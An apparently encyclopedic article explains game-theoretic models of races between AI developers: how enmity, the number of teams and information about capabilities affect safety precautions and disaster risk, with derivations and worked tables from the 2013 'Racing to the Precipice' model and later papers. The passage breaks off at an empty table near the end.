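# Enmity and information in formal models of AI development races

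## The race to build AI first, described as a game

In an artificial intelligence (AI) race, several developers compete to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Precautions slow a developer down, so a team that skips some of them can overtake a more careful rival, but if its system then fails, the damage may reach everyone. Researchers have studied this conflict in formal models for more than a decade. Two of their results are that teams take fewer precautions the more each would mind a rival's success, and that true information about the teams' abilities can make a disaster more likely. Both go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report whose model later papers extend or dispute.

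### Speed against safety

People who build the most advanced systems now describe the conflict in much the same terms. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The news outlet Axios (2026) reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that the signatories think no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) write in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

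*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes harms from a race besides skipped precautions. If all parties put enormous value on finishing first, the world would probably have less time to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The race would also draw time and resources away from safety research and encourage secrecy.

Axios calls the race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the label in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) They agree that a racer gives up some safety for a competitive advantage, and they find that the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma as a supporter of racing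 would see them. But they reject that view of the payoffs. They argue that supporters may overestimate the gains from racing, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too, so it does not serve even the racer's own interest.

A verbal dispute of this kind is hard to settle because it leaves unstated how large the risk is, how much the loser loses and what each competitor knows about the other. A formal model has to specify all of these. One can then change one of them, hold the rest fixed and work out what follows, though the answer holds only for the situation the model describes.

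### A small game and its equilibrium

Formal models of the race to build AI usually use game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that it deals with situations in which each agent's best action depends on what it expects the others to do.

In a simple version of the game, with numbers invented for illustration, two equally able laboratories each choose to work carefully or hastily. The first to finish gets a prize worth 1 if its system works, and the other gets nothing. Hasty work ends in disaster one time in five, and careful work never does. A disaster is worth 0 to both. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one hurries, it is certain to finish first. Each laboratory can therefore expect 0.5 if both are careful and 0.4 if both are hasty, while a laboratory that hurries alone can expect 0.8.

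| | B careful | B hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | A 0.5, B 0.5 | A 0, B 0.8 |
| A hasty | A 0.8, B 0 | A 0.4, B 0.4 |

If both laboratories work carefully, either can raise its payoff from 0.5 to 0.8 by hurrying instead, so the arrangement does not last. If both hurry, a laboratory that switches to careful work on its own loses the race and its payoff drops from 0.4 to 0, so neither has a reason to switch. A set of choices like this, where no player gains by changing only its own choice, is called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the players. Here, both laboratories would prefer that both work carefully, but neither can bring that about alone.

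The answer changes if haste ends in disaster three times in five. A laboratory that is hasty alone can then expect only 0.4, less than the 0.5 it gets when both are careful, so mutual care is an equilibrium. Mutual haste, at 0.2 each, is also an equilibrium, because a laboratory that turns careful alone still gets nothing. Which of the two occurs depends on what each laboratory expects the other to do. People who disagree about whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma mostly disagree about which payoffs belong in such a table.

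### The model of 2013

Armstrong and colleagues replace the choice between careful and hasty with a sliding scale, and they let the teams differ in ability. There are n teams. Each has a capability x, which is its ability to build the AI before the cost of precautions (the report uses the letter c for it at first). Each team also picks a safety level s, anywhere from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Its score is

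score = x − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The safety level thus enters twice. It slows the team down, point for point, and it equals the probability that the AI causes no disaster if that team wins. With probability 1 − s the winner causes one. The precautions of the losing teams have no bearing on the outcome, because those teams never finish.

Each team's capability, x, is a random number between 0 and μ, independent of the others, with every value equally likely. The upper limit, μ, measures how important capability is. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so its effect on the race depends on how large a point is compared with the differences between teams, as two examples calculated for this report show. With μ at 0.5, the most capable team possible scores −0.5 if it takes complete precautions, and it loses to a team with no capability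 that takes no precautions and scores 0. With μ at 10, two teams' capabilities differ by about 3.3 points on average, and a team that drops every precaution gains only one. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the model to a proposed pledge by AI firms to donate much of any extreme profits, and interprets μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

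Next come the payoffs. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to it, where e is the team's enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who succeeds. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0.4, the example of Bova and colleagues, it is 40% as bad. Write s_win for the winner's safety level. Before anyone knows whether the AI will work, the teams can expect

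winner: s_win × 1 + (1 − s_win) × 0 = s_win

each loser: s_win × (1 − e) + (1 − s_win) × 0 = (1 − e) × s_win

A losing team therefore has a stake in the caution of the team that beat it, unless e is 1.

The word "enmity" implies more hostility than the quantity requires. Bova and colleagues suggest two reasons why a firm might prefer a rival's success to a disaster: the advantage of being first may be modest, or the disaster may threaten a wider economy that the firm cares about. Neither reason has much to do with liking the rival. By the same reasoning, a firm with no hostile feelings can have an e close to 1 if second place is worth almost nothing to it.

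### One race, with numbers

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, while team B has a capability of 0.6 and chooses 0.2. A scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and B scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so B wins despite being less capable, because it took fewer precautions. The risk of disaster is 1 − 0.2, or 80%. If e is 0.5, B's expected payoff is 0.2 and A's is half that, 0.1.

These choices are not a Nash equilibrium. Given what B does, A could lower its safety level from 0.5 to 0.39, score 0.41 and win. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.1 to 0.39. The risk of disaster would also fall, from 80% to 61%, because A would still be more careful than B. A team that reduces its precautions can therefore make the world safer if doing so keeps a more reckless team from finishing first.

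But B may respond by cutting its own safety, and A may then cut again. Armstrong and colleagues describe each team reducing its safety slightly in response to the others until they reach an equilibrium, where no team gains by cutting further. They model only the equilibrium, not the steps leading to it. The equilibrium depends on e and on how A could have known what B's score would be, which the example did not explain.

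### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model three times, changing only what the teams know when they choose s.

With no information, a team knows nobody's capability, not even its own. It can base its choice of safety level only on n, μ and e, which are the same for everyone, so all teams choose the same level in the equilibrium that the three authors study. With private information, a team knows only its own capability, x. Its plan is a rule, s(x), which gives a safety level for each capability it might turn out to have. With public information, every team knows every capability, and therefore the capability gap Δ, which is the leader's x minus the runner-up's.

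With private information, a team does not know its rivals' capabilities, so it cannot tell exactly what they will do, even if it knows the rule they follow. It picks the s that does best on average over the capabilities they might have. Game theorists call the result a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. In each of the three cases, Armstrong and colleagues average the probability of a disaster over all the capabilities that the teams might have. They then compare this average, the disaster risk, across the cases.

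"Racing to the Precipice" defends the assumption that a team does not know its own capability by arguing that AI research in 2013 was close to that state. People and organisations had a fair idea of their resources and knowledge, but they did not know how hard AI was or which routes led to it, so they could not say how capable they were of building it. This argument is probably weaker now. Fudenberg and Koh, writing in September 2026, assume that a firm knows about its internal systems and that its rivals learn of them only after a delay, when the firm deploys them. Something between private and public information seems to describe the leading companies better today, though even they do not know how far they are from the finish.

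### The claims, and the idea of an information hazard

Armstrong and colleagues claim that a disaster becomes more likely as enmity rises and as capability matters less relative to risk-taking. They also claim that extra teams add to the danger, except in some cases of private information. They regard these claims as intuitive, but call it surprising that the danger also increases as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Their abstract slightly overstates this last result. In their results, teams are always safest with no information, but public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low.

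They class the finding as an information hazard. The term comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines it as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom sets aside false information, which can also do harm, often in obvious ways. Some of his examples are just as obvious, such as publishing a lethal pathogen's genetic sequence. Others involve strategy. A blackmailer cannot coerce a victim who has not heard the threat. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can no longer be relied on to swerve at the last moment, so a rational opponent who sees the blindfold swerves first.

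In chicken, though, one driver's ignorance helps that driver at the other's expense, while in the AI race, shared ignorance lowers the risk of a disaster that every team wants to avoid. Learning more raises that risk even if no team misuses the information and each makes the best choice it can with what it knows.

This falls short of an argument for secrecy. Bostrom catalogued possible harms without weighing them against the benefits of information. Armstrong and colleagues also caution that secrecy can hinder trust, which would make it harder for the teams to reach an agreement if they need one.

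### Publication, and what the authors left out

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research institute at Oxford University, issued the report in October 2013. Shulman contributed to it as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), takes up six pages of *AI & Society*. Its abstract is almost the same as the report's, but Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) added a final sentence saying that if the results persist in more realistic models, they point to ways of making the safe development of AI more likely.

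The condition matters, since the three authors had themselves listed much that a more realistic model would contain:

- Real teams would have rough estimates of capability. In the model they know a capability exactly or not at all.
- Enmity could differ from one pair of teams to another. In the model every team feels the same e towards every other.
- Teams could be unsure how safe their precautions make them, or what will follow from success.
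- Some teams might hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to the other's triumph, which would put e above 1. The report stops at 1.
- A race could unfold over time. In the model the teams go straight to the equilibrium.

Because of the last of these, Fudenberg and Koh class the model as a static game, in which developers make their decisions once and for all. A team therefore cannot see a rival slow down and then slow down too.

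Bova and colleagues point out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally, since each receives a payoff of 0. This suits the existential catastrophe the original authors had in mind. Bova and colleagues think it could also fit a lesser accident, such as one that led to a complete ban on the technology. It would fit poorly if most of the damage fell on the team responsible, because that team's rivals would then have less to fear from its haste. Bova and colleagues also mention that the model leaves out things real competitors do, such as lobbying, collaborating, and monitoring or punishing one another. A team in the model also can't win customers through a reputation for being careful, and its precautions only slow it down until the race is over.

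## How the weight placed on a rival's victory lowers safety

The effect of enmity is easiest to see in the no-information case, where all n teams choose the same safety level s in equilibrium and each therefore wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, while the others stay at s. In equilibrium, the team gains nothing by doing this.

### Deriving the safety level

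The cut in safety raises the team's score by ε. This changes the result only if the team would otherwise have finished second, less than ε behind the winner. Each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of finishing second. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, the probability that the winner's margin is below ε is about nε/μ. Multiplying these probabilities gives the increase in the team's chance of winning, ε/μ. Armstrong and colleagues state this figure without the intermediate steps. The number of teams cancels out because a team with more rivals finishes second less often but tends to be closer behind when it does.

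If the team wins, it can expect s, and if a rival wins, it can expect (1 − e)s. Winning instead of losing is therefore worth the difference, es, and

gain from the cut = (ε/μ) × es

The cut also makes the team's own AI more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. That matters only if the team wins, and it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, so

cost of the cut = ε × 1/n

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost. Dividing both by ε leaves

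es/μ = 1/n, and so s = μ/(en)

A safety level cannot exceed 1, so teams take complete precautions whenever this formula gives 1 or more, which happens when e is at most μ/n. The disaster risk is zero up to that threshold and 1 − μ/(en) above it.

The teams stop cutting safety before it reaches zero because the gain contains the factor s. As everyone's safety falls, winning is worth less, since the winner's AI is more likely to fail. Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, so the formula gives s = 0.5. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one team cuts its safety to 0.4, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, but its expected payoff drops to 0.238. If it raises its safety to 0.6 instead, its chance of winning drops to 40.5% and its expected payoff to 0.243.

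The formula gives these safety levels for μ = 1, with the disaster risk in brackets (calculated for this report):

| Enmity (e) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 (0%) | 1 (0%) |
| 0.5 | 1 (0%) | 0.40 (60%) |
| 0.75 | 0.67 (33%) | 0.27 (73%) |
| 1 | 0.50 (50%) | 0.20 (80%) |

With two teams, enmity has no effect on the risk until it passes 0.5. The risk then rises steeply at first and more slowly later. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 17 percentage points, while going from 0.9 to 1 adds fewer than 6. A small reduction in enmity would therefore improve safety only slightly between bitter enemies, but could remove the risk altogether between teams just above the threshold.

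### Why more teams take fewer precautions

Five teams reach the threshold at an enmity of only 0.2. In this case, a crowded race is more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, not because the competitors are closer together. A team gains the same amount from cutting safety whatever the number of teams, n, but its haste can cause a disaster only if it wins. One of five teams wins less often than one of two, so it has less reason to hold back. Enmity, e, and the number of teams enter the formula only as the product en, so halving either has the same effect on safety.

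Later models with a different structure give results in the same direction. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The paper finds that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely once AGI arrives.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the stakes of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, one laboratory wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning. In the model, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. These percentages illustrate a scenario and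 are not a forecast, since Gan took the 75% from other researchers' worked example and fitted the model to it. Gan also assumed that adding a laboratory creates no danger by itself. Without that assumption, individual laboratories may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five laboratories.

### Working out enmity from payoffs

Few people would describe their aims on a scale on which success is worth 1 and a disaster 0. But any three payoffs will fit that scale, provided that success is better than a disaster. Call them W for winning, R for a rival's success and D for a disaster. Subtract D from each and divide by W − D. A team that maximises its expected payoff makes the same choices on the new scale as on the old one. Winning is now worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's success (R − D)/(W − D). The model sets this last value at 1 − e,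 so

e = (W − R)/(W − D)

Enmity is what a team loses if a rival wins, as a fraction of what it loses in a disaster. (It exceeds 1 if R is below D.)

A team that values winning at 1, a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −9 has an enmity of 1/10, or 0.1. It takes no pleasure in the rival's success, but it fears a disaster nine times as much as it wants to win. A team that values winning at 1, a rival's success at 0.9 and a disaster at 0 also has an enmity of 0.1. It has no special fear of disaster and is almost as pleased by a rival's success as by its own. In the model, the two teams behave identically. With μ = 1, either would take complete precautions in a race of up to ten teams with this enmity.

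So one can lower e without making the competitors any friendlier. If a team with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1 comes to believe that a disaster would be three times as bad for it, its enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) prove a related result for two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, in a version of the model where luck can decide the winner. The race never becomes less safe as the average harm from a disaster rises, whatever the states know about each other. They suggest that democracies would give that harm more weight than autocracies would, because democracies take more care to limit casualties in war. This suggestion extrapolates from conventional wars, and a democracy in their model also takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

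D includes only losses that the team itself cares about. A company whose owners can lose no more than their investment may value a disaster at 0 and second place at little more, so its e is near 1 even if the public would suffer terribly.

The conversion can also be used to look for the effect of enmity in Gan's model. In that model, a laboratory that survives keeps its enterprise value and the winner also receives the prize, so a laboratory's enmity is the prize divided by the sum of the prize and the enterprise value. With three laboratories, Gan varies only the size of the prize. Converted to enmity for this report, his results are a 49% risk of catastrophe at e = 0.5, 75% at e = 0.75 and 81% at e = 0.9. This is decent support for the 2013 result because the models differ in what competitors choose. Gan's laboratories choose their speed and keep their safety effort fixed, while the teams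 of Armstrong and colleagues choose precautions.

### Where enmity comes from

Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute enmity to two sources, an existing rivalry and the amount of power that the technology would shift to the winner. Their example of rivalry is the atomic bomb. The US government overrode some of the concerns of Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer because it feared that Germany would get the bomb first. They write that it would presumably have accepted less risk if the other country building one had been the United Kingdom. Their examples for the shift in power are fighter jets and tanks. Even bitter rivals are unlikely to take many safety risks to develop the next generation of these, since the side that finishes second is only slightly worse off.

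They present these as alternative reasons for high enmity, but their examples suggest that high enmity requires both. A British bomb would not have alarmed Washington much, even though it would have shifted a great deal of power, and a hostile country's new tank alarms its enemies but shifts little power. They also complicate the wartime example in a note, which cites Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war. The power that the bomb promised might explain those risks, but fear of a German bomb cannot.

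For AI companies, which can have a high e without any ill will, the size of the shift probably matters more.

### Ways to lower it

Armstrong and colleagues list several ways to reduce enmity: building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. Trust and common aims reduce the rivalry, while sharing technology reduces how much the losing team loses. They add that teams that coordinate this well might also agree to depart from the equilibrium when a race is especially dangerous.

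Gan examines an extreme form of technology sharing, in which every laboratory immediately publishes all its findings on capability. No laboratory can then get ahead, so working faster no longer improves its odds of winning the prize. Each laboratory's research also advances the whole industry, so each considers all the danger its own work adds. In his scenario, the laboratories slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly, and the risk falls from 75% to 6%. He notes that real publication would achieve less because it is delayed, companies withhold some research, and foreign competitors can read what they publish. The last limitation matters for AI because a race between countries would continue with better-informed participants.

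A more modest idea is to share only the work on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes joint safety research as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. It cites the concern in OpenAI's charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In the 2013 model, such research would make safety require less effort relative to the difficulty of building the AI. This amounts to a larger μ, so it would raise s, while e would stay the same. Gan's results suggest that part of this benefit would be lost. In his model, laboratories speed up when safety research becomes more productive, which offsets between 26% and 34% of the gain.

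He reaches a similar verdict on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. It commits them to internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed and no penalties. The accord changes neither W nor R in the formula, so it does not change enmity.

Mergers reduce the number of teams, n, and according to Armstrong and colleagues, encouraging them is the most helpful way to influence that number. With μ = 1 and e = 1, going from three teams to two lowers the risk from 67% to 50%, while going from five to four lowers it only from 80% to 75% (calculated for this report). Early mergers in a crowded field therefore reduce risk the least, at least if the merged team is no more or less capable than its parts. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more guarded and find that consolidation can improve welfare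 in some environments. Competition law is another obstacle, and Gan mentions that even the regular meetings planned under the accord may raise antitrust concerns.

### A pledge to give the prize away

Economists have worked out the Windfall Clause more fully in terms of this model than any other proposal. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggest that AI firms sign a binding promise to donate a meaningful part of their profits if these ever become enormous, for example above 1% of the world's economic output. They mainly aim to compensate people who lose their jobs to AI and to limit inequality. They argue that American company law permits such a promise, since a firm gives up little by promising money it will probably never earn.

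Bova and colleagues ask whether the promise would also make the race safer. In their model the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. The firms may value the donated money less than money they keep, so Bova and colleagues define a "donation enmity", here written d, on the same scale as e. At d = 0.4, giving the whole prize to the chosen causes is 40% as bad as a disaster. If the AI works, the payoffs become

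winner: (1 − τ) + τ(1 − d) = 1 − τd

each loser: (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)

Winner and losers value the donation equally, so it cancels out of the difference between them, which shrinks from e to (1 − τ)e. Putting these payoffs into the conversion formula gives

effective enmity = e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

which the firms treat exactly as they would treat e in a race without the clause. If d is 1, the pledge achieves nothing. A firm that regards the donation as no better than a disaster has just as much reason to hurry as before.

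Return to the two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, which choose s = 0.5 and can each expect 0.25. Suppose both pledge five eighths of the prize to causes with d = 0.4. Their effective enmity falls to 0.5, which is the threshold, and they take complete precautions. The winner now gets 0.75 and the loser 0.375, so each can expect 0.56 before the race, more than twice as much as without the pledge. (These numbers were calculated for this report, because Bova and colleagues concentrate on the case where every firm knows every capability.)

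The main example has two firms, with μ = 2 and e = 0.5. A pledge of the entire prize removes all enmity and guarantees full safety, and it leaves the firms better off as long as d is at most about 0.4. This limit rises with more firms, higher enmity or a smaller μ. A firm expects to gain little from a very dangerous race, so it loses little by signing the pledge. With enough competitors the limit exceeds e, so firms would sign even when they would rather see a rival keep the money than give it away themselves.

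The clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed. Without this condition, a firm could stay out, benefit from the safer race and keep the whole prize if it won.

### Whether anyone would believe it

In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge by all laboratories to go slowly would fail during the race, because each would gain by speeding up again. A promise to share profits is more likely to fail after the race, when the winner owes an enormous sum and may have no serious competitor left. Bova and colleagues concede that such a firm might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. They reply that firms have a strong incentive to find a way to bind themselves, because they have a lot to gain from the promise. This explains why firms would want a credible commitment, but not how they could make one.

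The legal problems may begin well before a firm is that powerful. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis of the clause under English law, raises the concern that a breach would in practice have no remedy, partly because of how courts calculate damages.

Doubt weakens the clause even if the winner would pay, because firms choose their precautions before they know whether it will. Suppose the two teams in the example think there is a 50% chance that a court could make the winner pay, and that the winner would otherwise keep everything. The pledge of five eighths then counts for half as much. Effective enmity is 0.79 instead of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 36% instead of zero (calculated for this report).

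Firms might also change their minds about the clause as they learn where they stand. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would have no incentive to leave it mid-race, which seems too strong. When all capabilities are public, a leader whose gap Δ is at least e takes complete precautions anyway, as the next section explains. The clause makes such a leader no safer and takes away part of its prize, as the paper's own analysis of the separate cases shows. By this report's calculation, the leader is in this position in 56% of races with two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5. The paper's argument is stronger for close races, where the clause is also most needed.

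*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* disputes the assumption that winner and losers value the donation equally. It argues that the clause would mainly benefit the winning firm's managers, leaving them with more effective wealth and power than ordinary corporate governance would. If those managers decide where the money goes, they may value the donation almost as highly as the prize, while the losers value it no more than a rival's profits. The gap between winning and losing then stays close to e, however large the pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues do want the distribution of the money to be secure from improper influence, and they envisage a separate body to receive it. The safety of the race depends as much on that body's independence as on the size of the pledge.

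## What changes when teams learn their own and each other's capabilities

With no information, every team chooses the same safety level, μ/(en) capped at 1, because it cannot tell whether it is weak or strong. A team that knows more can adjust its precautions to its position. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks. When all capabilities are public, the risks come from teams with similar capabilities.

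### Private information: weak teams take the risks

For the private case, in which each team follows a rule s(x), Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team always gets a higher score. They argue that if extra capability lowered a team's chance of winning, the team would destroy some of that capability. The most capable team therefore wins, and a team with capability x wins with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹, the probability that all n − 1 of its rivals are below x.

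Suppose that this team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its score rises by ε, and it can now beat some rivals that are slightly more capable. How many depends on how fast scores rise with capability. If s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, the score rises by only 1 − s′ for each extra unit of capability, because abler teams spend part of their advantage on precautions. The team therefore overtakes rivals that are up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable than itself. The chance that its strongest rival lies in this narrow band is the width of the band times (n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/μⁿ⁻¹. Winning instead of losing is worth es, as in the case without information, so

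gain from the cut = ε/(1 − s′) × (n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/μⁿ⁻¹ × es

cost of the cut = ε × (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹

In equilibrium the two are equal. Cancelling what they have in common leaves

(n − 1)es = x(1 − s′)

A rule that makes safety a fixed fraction of capability, s = ax, satisfies this equation. The rate s′ is then a, and solving for it gives a = 1/(en − e + 1). The equilibrium rule is therefore

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

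with a maximum of 1. Write T for en − e + 1. A team takes complete precautions if its capability is at least T, and proportionally fewer if it is below.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the rule is s = x/2. A team with a capability of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.1, and a team with 0.8 chooses 0.4. If either cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by two percentage points. But the weaker team would have won anyway in only 20% of races, and the stronger in 80%. The extra danger matters only in those races, so it lowers the weaker team's expected payoff by a quarter as much as the stronger team's.

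Learning its own capability never makes a team more careful, however capable it turns out to be (calculated for this report). In this example, the most capable team possible, with x = 1, chooses a safety level of 0.5, which is what every team would choose with no information. All the others choose less. In general, x/T never exceeds μ/(en), because T is never smaller than en. A strong team has to stay ahead of slightly weaker rivals, which have to stay ahead of weaker ones still, and so on down to a team with no capability, which takes no precautions.

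Armstrong and colleagues do not show that their rule is the only possible one, but Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that a two-competitor race has only one equilibrium in which both follow the same rule. Their formula allows for luck. Without luck, it reduces to x/(1 + e), which is Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 rule for n = 2.

The disaster risk follows from the winner's capability. If μ is below T, no team ever takes complete precautions. The best of n teams has an average capability of nμ/(n + 1), and dividing that by T gives the winner's average safety level:

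risk = 1 − nμ/((n + 1)T) if μ < T

If μ is larger, a disaster is possible only when every team is below T, since otherwise the winner takes complete precautions. That happens with probability (T/μ)ⁿ, and the average risk is then 1/(n + 1). Multiplying the two gives

risk = (T/μ)ⁿ/(n + 1) if μ ≥ T

### Public information: close rivals take the risks

When every team's capability is public, the leader needs to consider only the runner-up, because a level of precaution that keeps the runner-up from competing also deters the teams further behind.

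Suppose that the leader chooses a safety level of s. The runner-up starts Δ points behind, so it can overtake only with a safety level just below s − Δ, and that is also roughly what it could then expect. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap Δ is at least e. A level above Δ/e would give the runner-up a reason to cut its own precautions and win.

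In the first section's race, teams A and B had capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and e was 0.5. The gap is 0.2, so A chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. To overtake, B would have to choose a safety level just below 0.2, for an expected payoff of no more than 0.2. Losing also gives B an expected payoff of 0.2, half of 0.4, so it stays behind. The risk of disaster is 60%.

The following table gives the risk for this race and two others, with μ = 1 and e = 0.5 throughout (calculated for this report):

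| Capabilities of A and B | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0% | 47% | 60% |
| 0.8 and 0.3 | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0% | 80% | 60% |

When team A is ahead of team B, the risk under private information depends only on A's capability. Under public information, it depends only on the gap between the two teams' capabilities.

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues use the distribution of the gap between the best two of n teams. The gap averages μ/(n + 1). If μ is below e, the gap never reaches e, and the average safety level is simply this average divided by e:

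risk = 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e

If μ is larger, some leaders are so far ahead that Δ/e would exceed 1. Since safety stops at 1, the first formula overstates it, and the risk needs a correction:

risk = 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) if μ ≥ e

### The three cases compared

For two teams, the formulas give these disaster risks (calculated for this report):

| μ | Enmity (e) | No information | Private information | Public information |
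|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |

The rows for μ = 2 fit the 2013 abstract's claim that more knowledge means more danger, but the row for μ = 1 and e = 0.5 does not. In that row, the risk rises from zero to 55.6% when each team learns its own capability, then falls to 41.7% when the teams also learn each other's. Bova and colleagues write, more carefully, that more knowledge "can" raise the risk.

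Ignorance is safest in every row, and this holds for any number of teams. Comparing private and public information is less clear-cut because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues explain, learning a rival's capability has two opposite effects. Competitors that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut their precautions sharply. When μ is small, the safety gained in unequal races outweighs the safety lost in close ones.

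Public information is safer than private information at some values of μ for any enmity (e) below 1, though the range shrinks as enmity rises. With two teams, public information is safer until μ reaches about 2.17 at e = 0.25, 1.67 at e = 0.5 and 1.57 at e = 0.75. At e = 1, the two cases are equally dangerous up to μ = 1, and private information is safer above that. These results were calculated for this report. Armstrong and colleagues make the narrower claim that public information can be safer when μ and enmity are both low.

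Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for this crossover gives 2.42 instead of 1.67 at e = 0.5. The higher value cannot be right for the 2013 model, because the table shows that public information is already more dangerous at μ = 2. Replacing (e + 1)³ with (e + 1)² in their formula gives the correct value, so the error is probably a misprint. It does not affect their main finding that enough luck in the race can make public information safer even where the 2013 model favours private information.

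### Which equilibrium the leader plays

The case for public information depends on an assumption that the 2013 report does not discuss. The report shows that a runner-up will not challenge a leader whose safety level is Δ/e, but it does not rule out equilibria in which the leader is less careful.

If B takes no precautions in the earlier example, where A leads by 0.2 and e = 0.5, A can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without falling behind. If ties go to the leader, A chooses exactly 0.2 and wins. B cannot lower its safety below zero, and raising it would change nothing because B would still lose. Neither team gains by changing its own choice alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. The risk of disaster is 80%, compared with 60% in the equilibrium that Armstrong and colleagues report.

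A can likewise choose any safety level between 0.2 and 0.4 in equilibrium, with B's level 0.2 lower. More generally, if ties go to the leader and e is below 1, any leader safety level between Δ and Δ/e, capped at 1, is an equilibrium (calculated for this report). Armstrong and colleagues report the safest of these equilibria. At e = 1 the two ends of the range coincide, leaving only one level.

The choice of equilibrium can change whether public or private information is riskier. If leaders always chose the lowest safety level in the range, their safety would equal the gap, whatever the enmity. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk under public information would then be 66.7% instead of 41.7%, compared with 55.6% under private information. The abstract's claim would also hold throughout for two teams, in that more knowledge would never reduce the danger (calculated for this report).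 The exceptions exist only because the report selects the safest equilibrium.

There is a good argument for that selection, however. In the less safe equilibria, the runner-up takes so few precautions that it would be worse off winning than losing. If B takes none and wins, a disaster is certain and B gets 0. If it loses to A, whose safety level is 0.2, it can expect 0.1. B's lack of precautions does it no harm only because it is certain to lose. If it had even a slight chance of winning by luck, it would do better to raise its safety level.

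Emery-Xu and colleagues give this argument a mathematical basis. In their model, luck can decide the race, so there is exactly one equilibrium when information is public. As the role of luck shrinks to zero, the leader's safety level in that equilibrium approaches Δ/e and the runner-up's approaches (1 − e)Δ/e, which are 0.4 and 0.2 for A and B. These levels are at the top of the range. Every real race involves some luck, so the safest equilibrium is the more believable one, and the exceptions to the abstract's claim are more believable too.

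### When capability matters more

As μ grows, the risk falls much faster with private information than with public information. For two teams with e = 0.5, the figures are (calculated for this report):

| μ | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|
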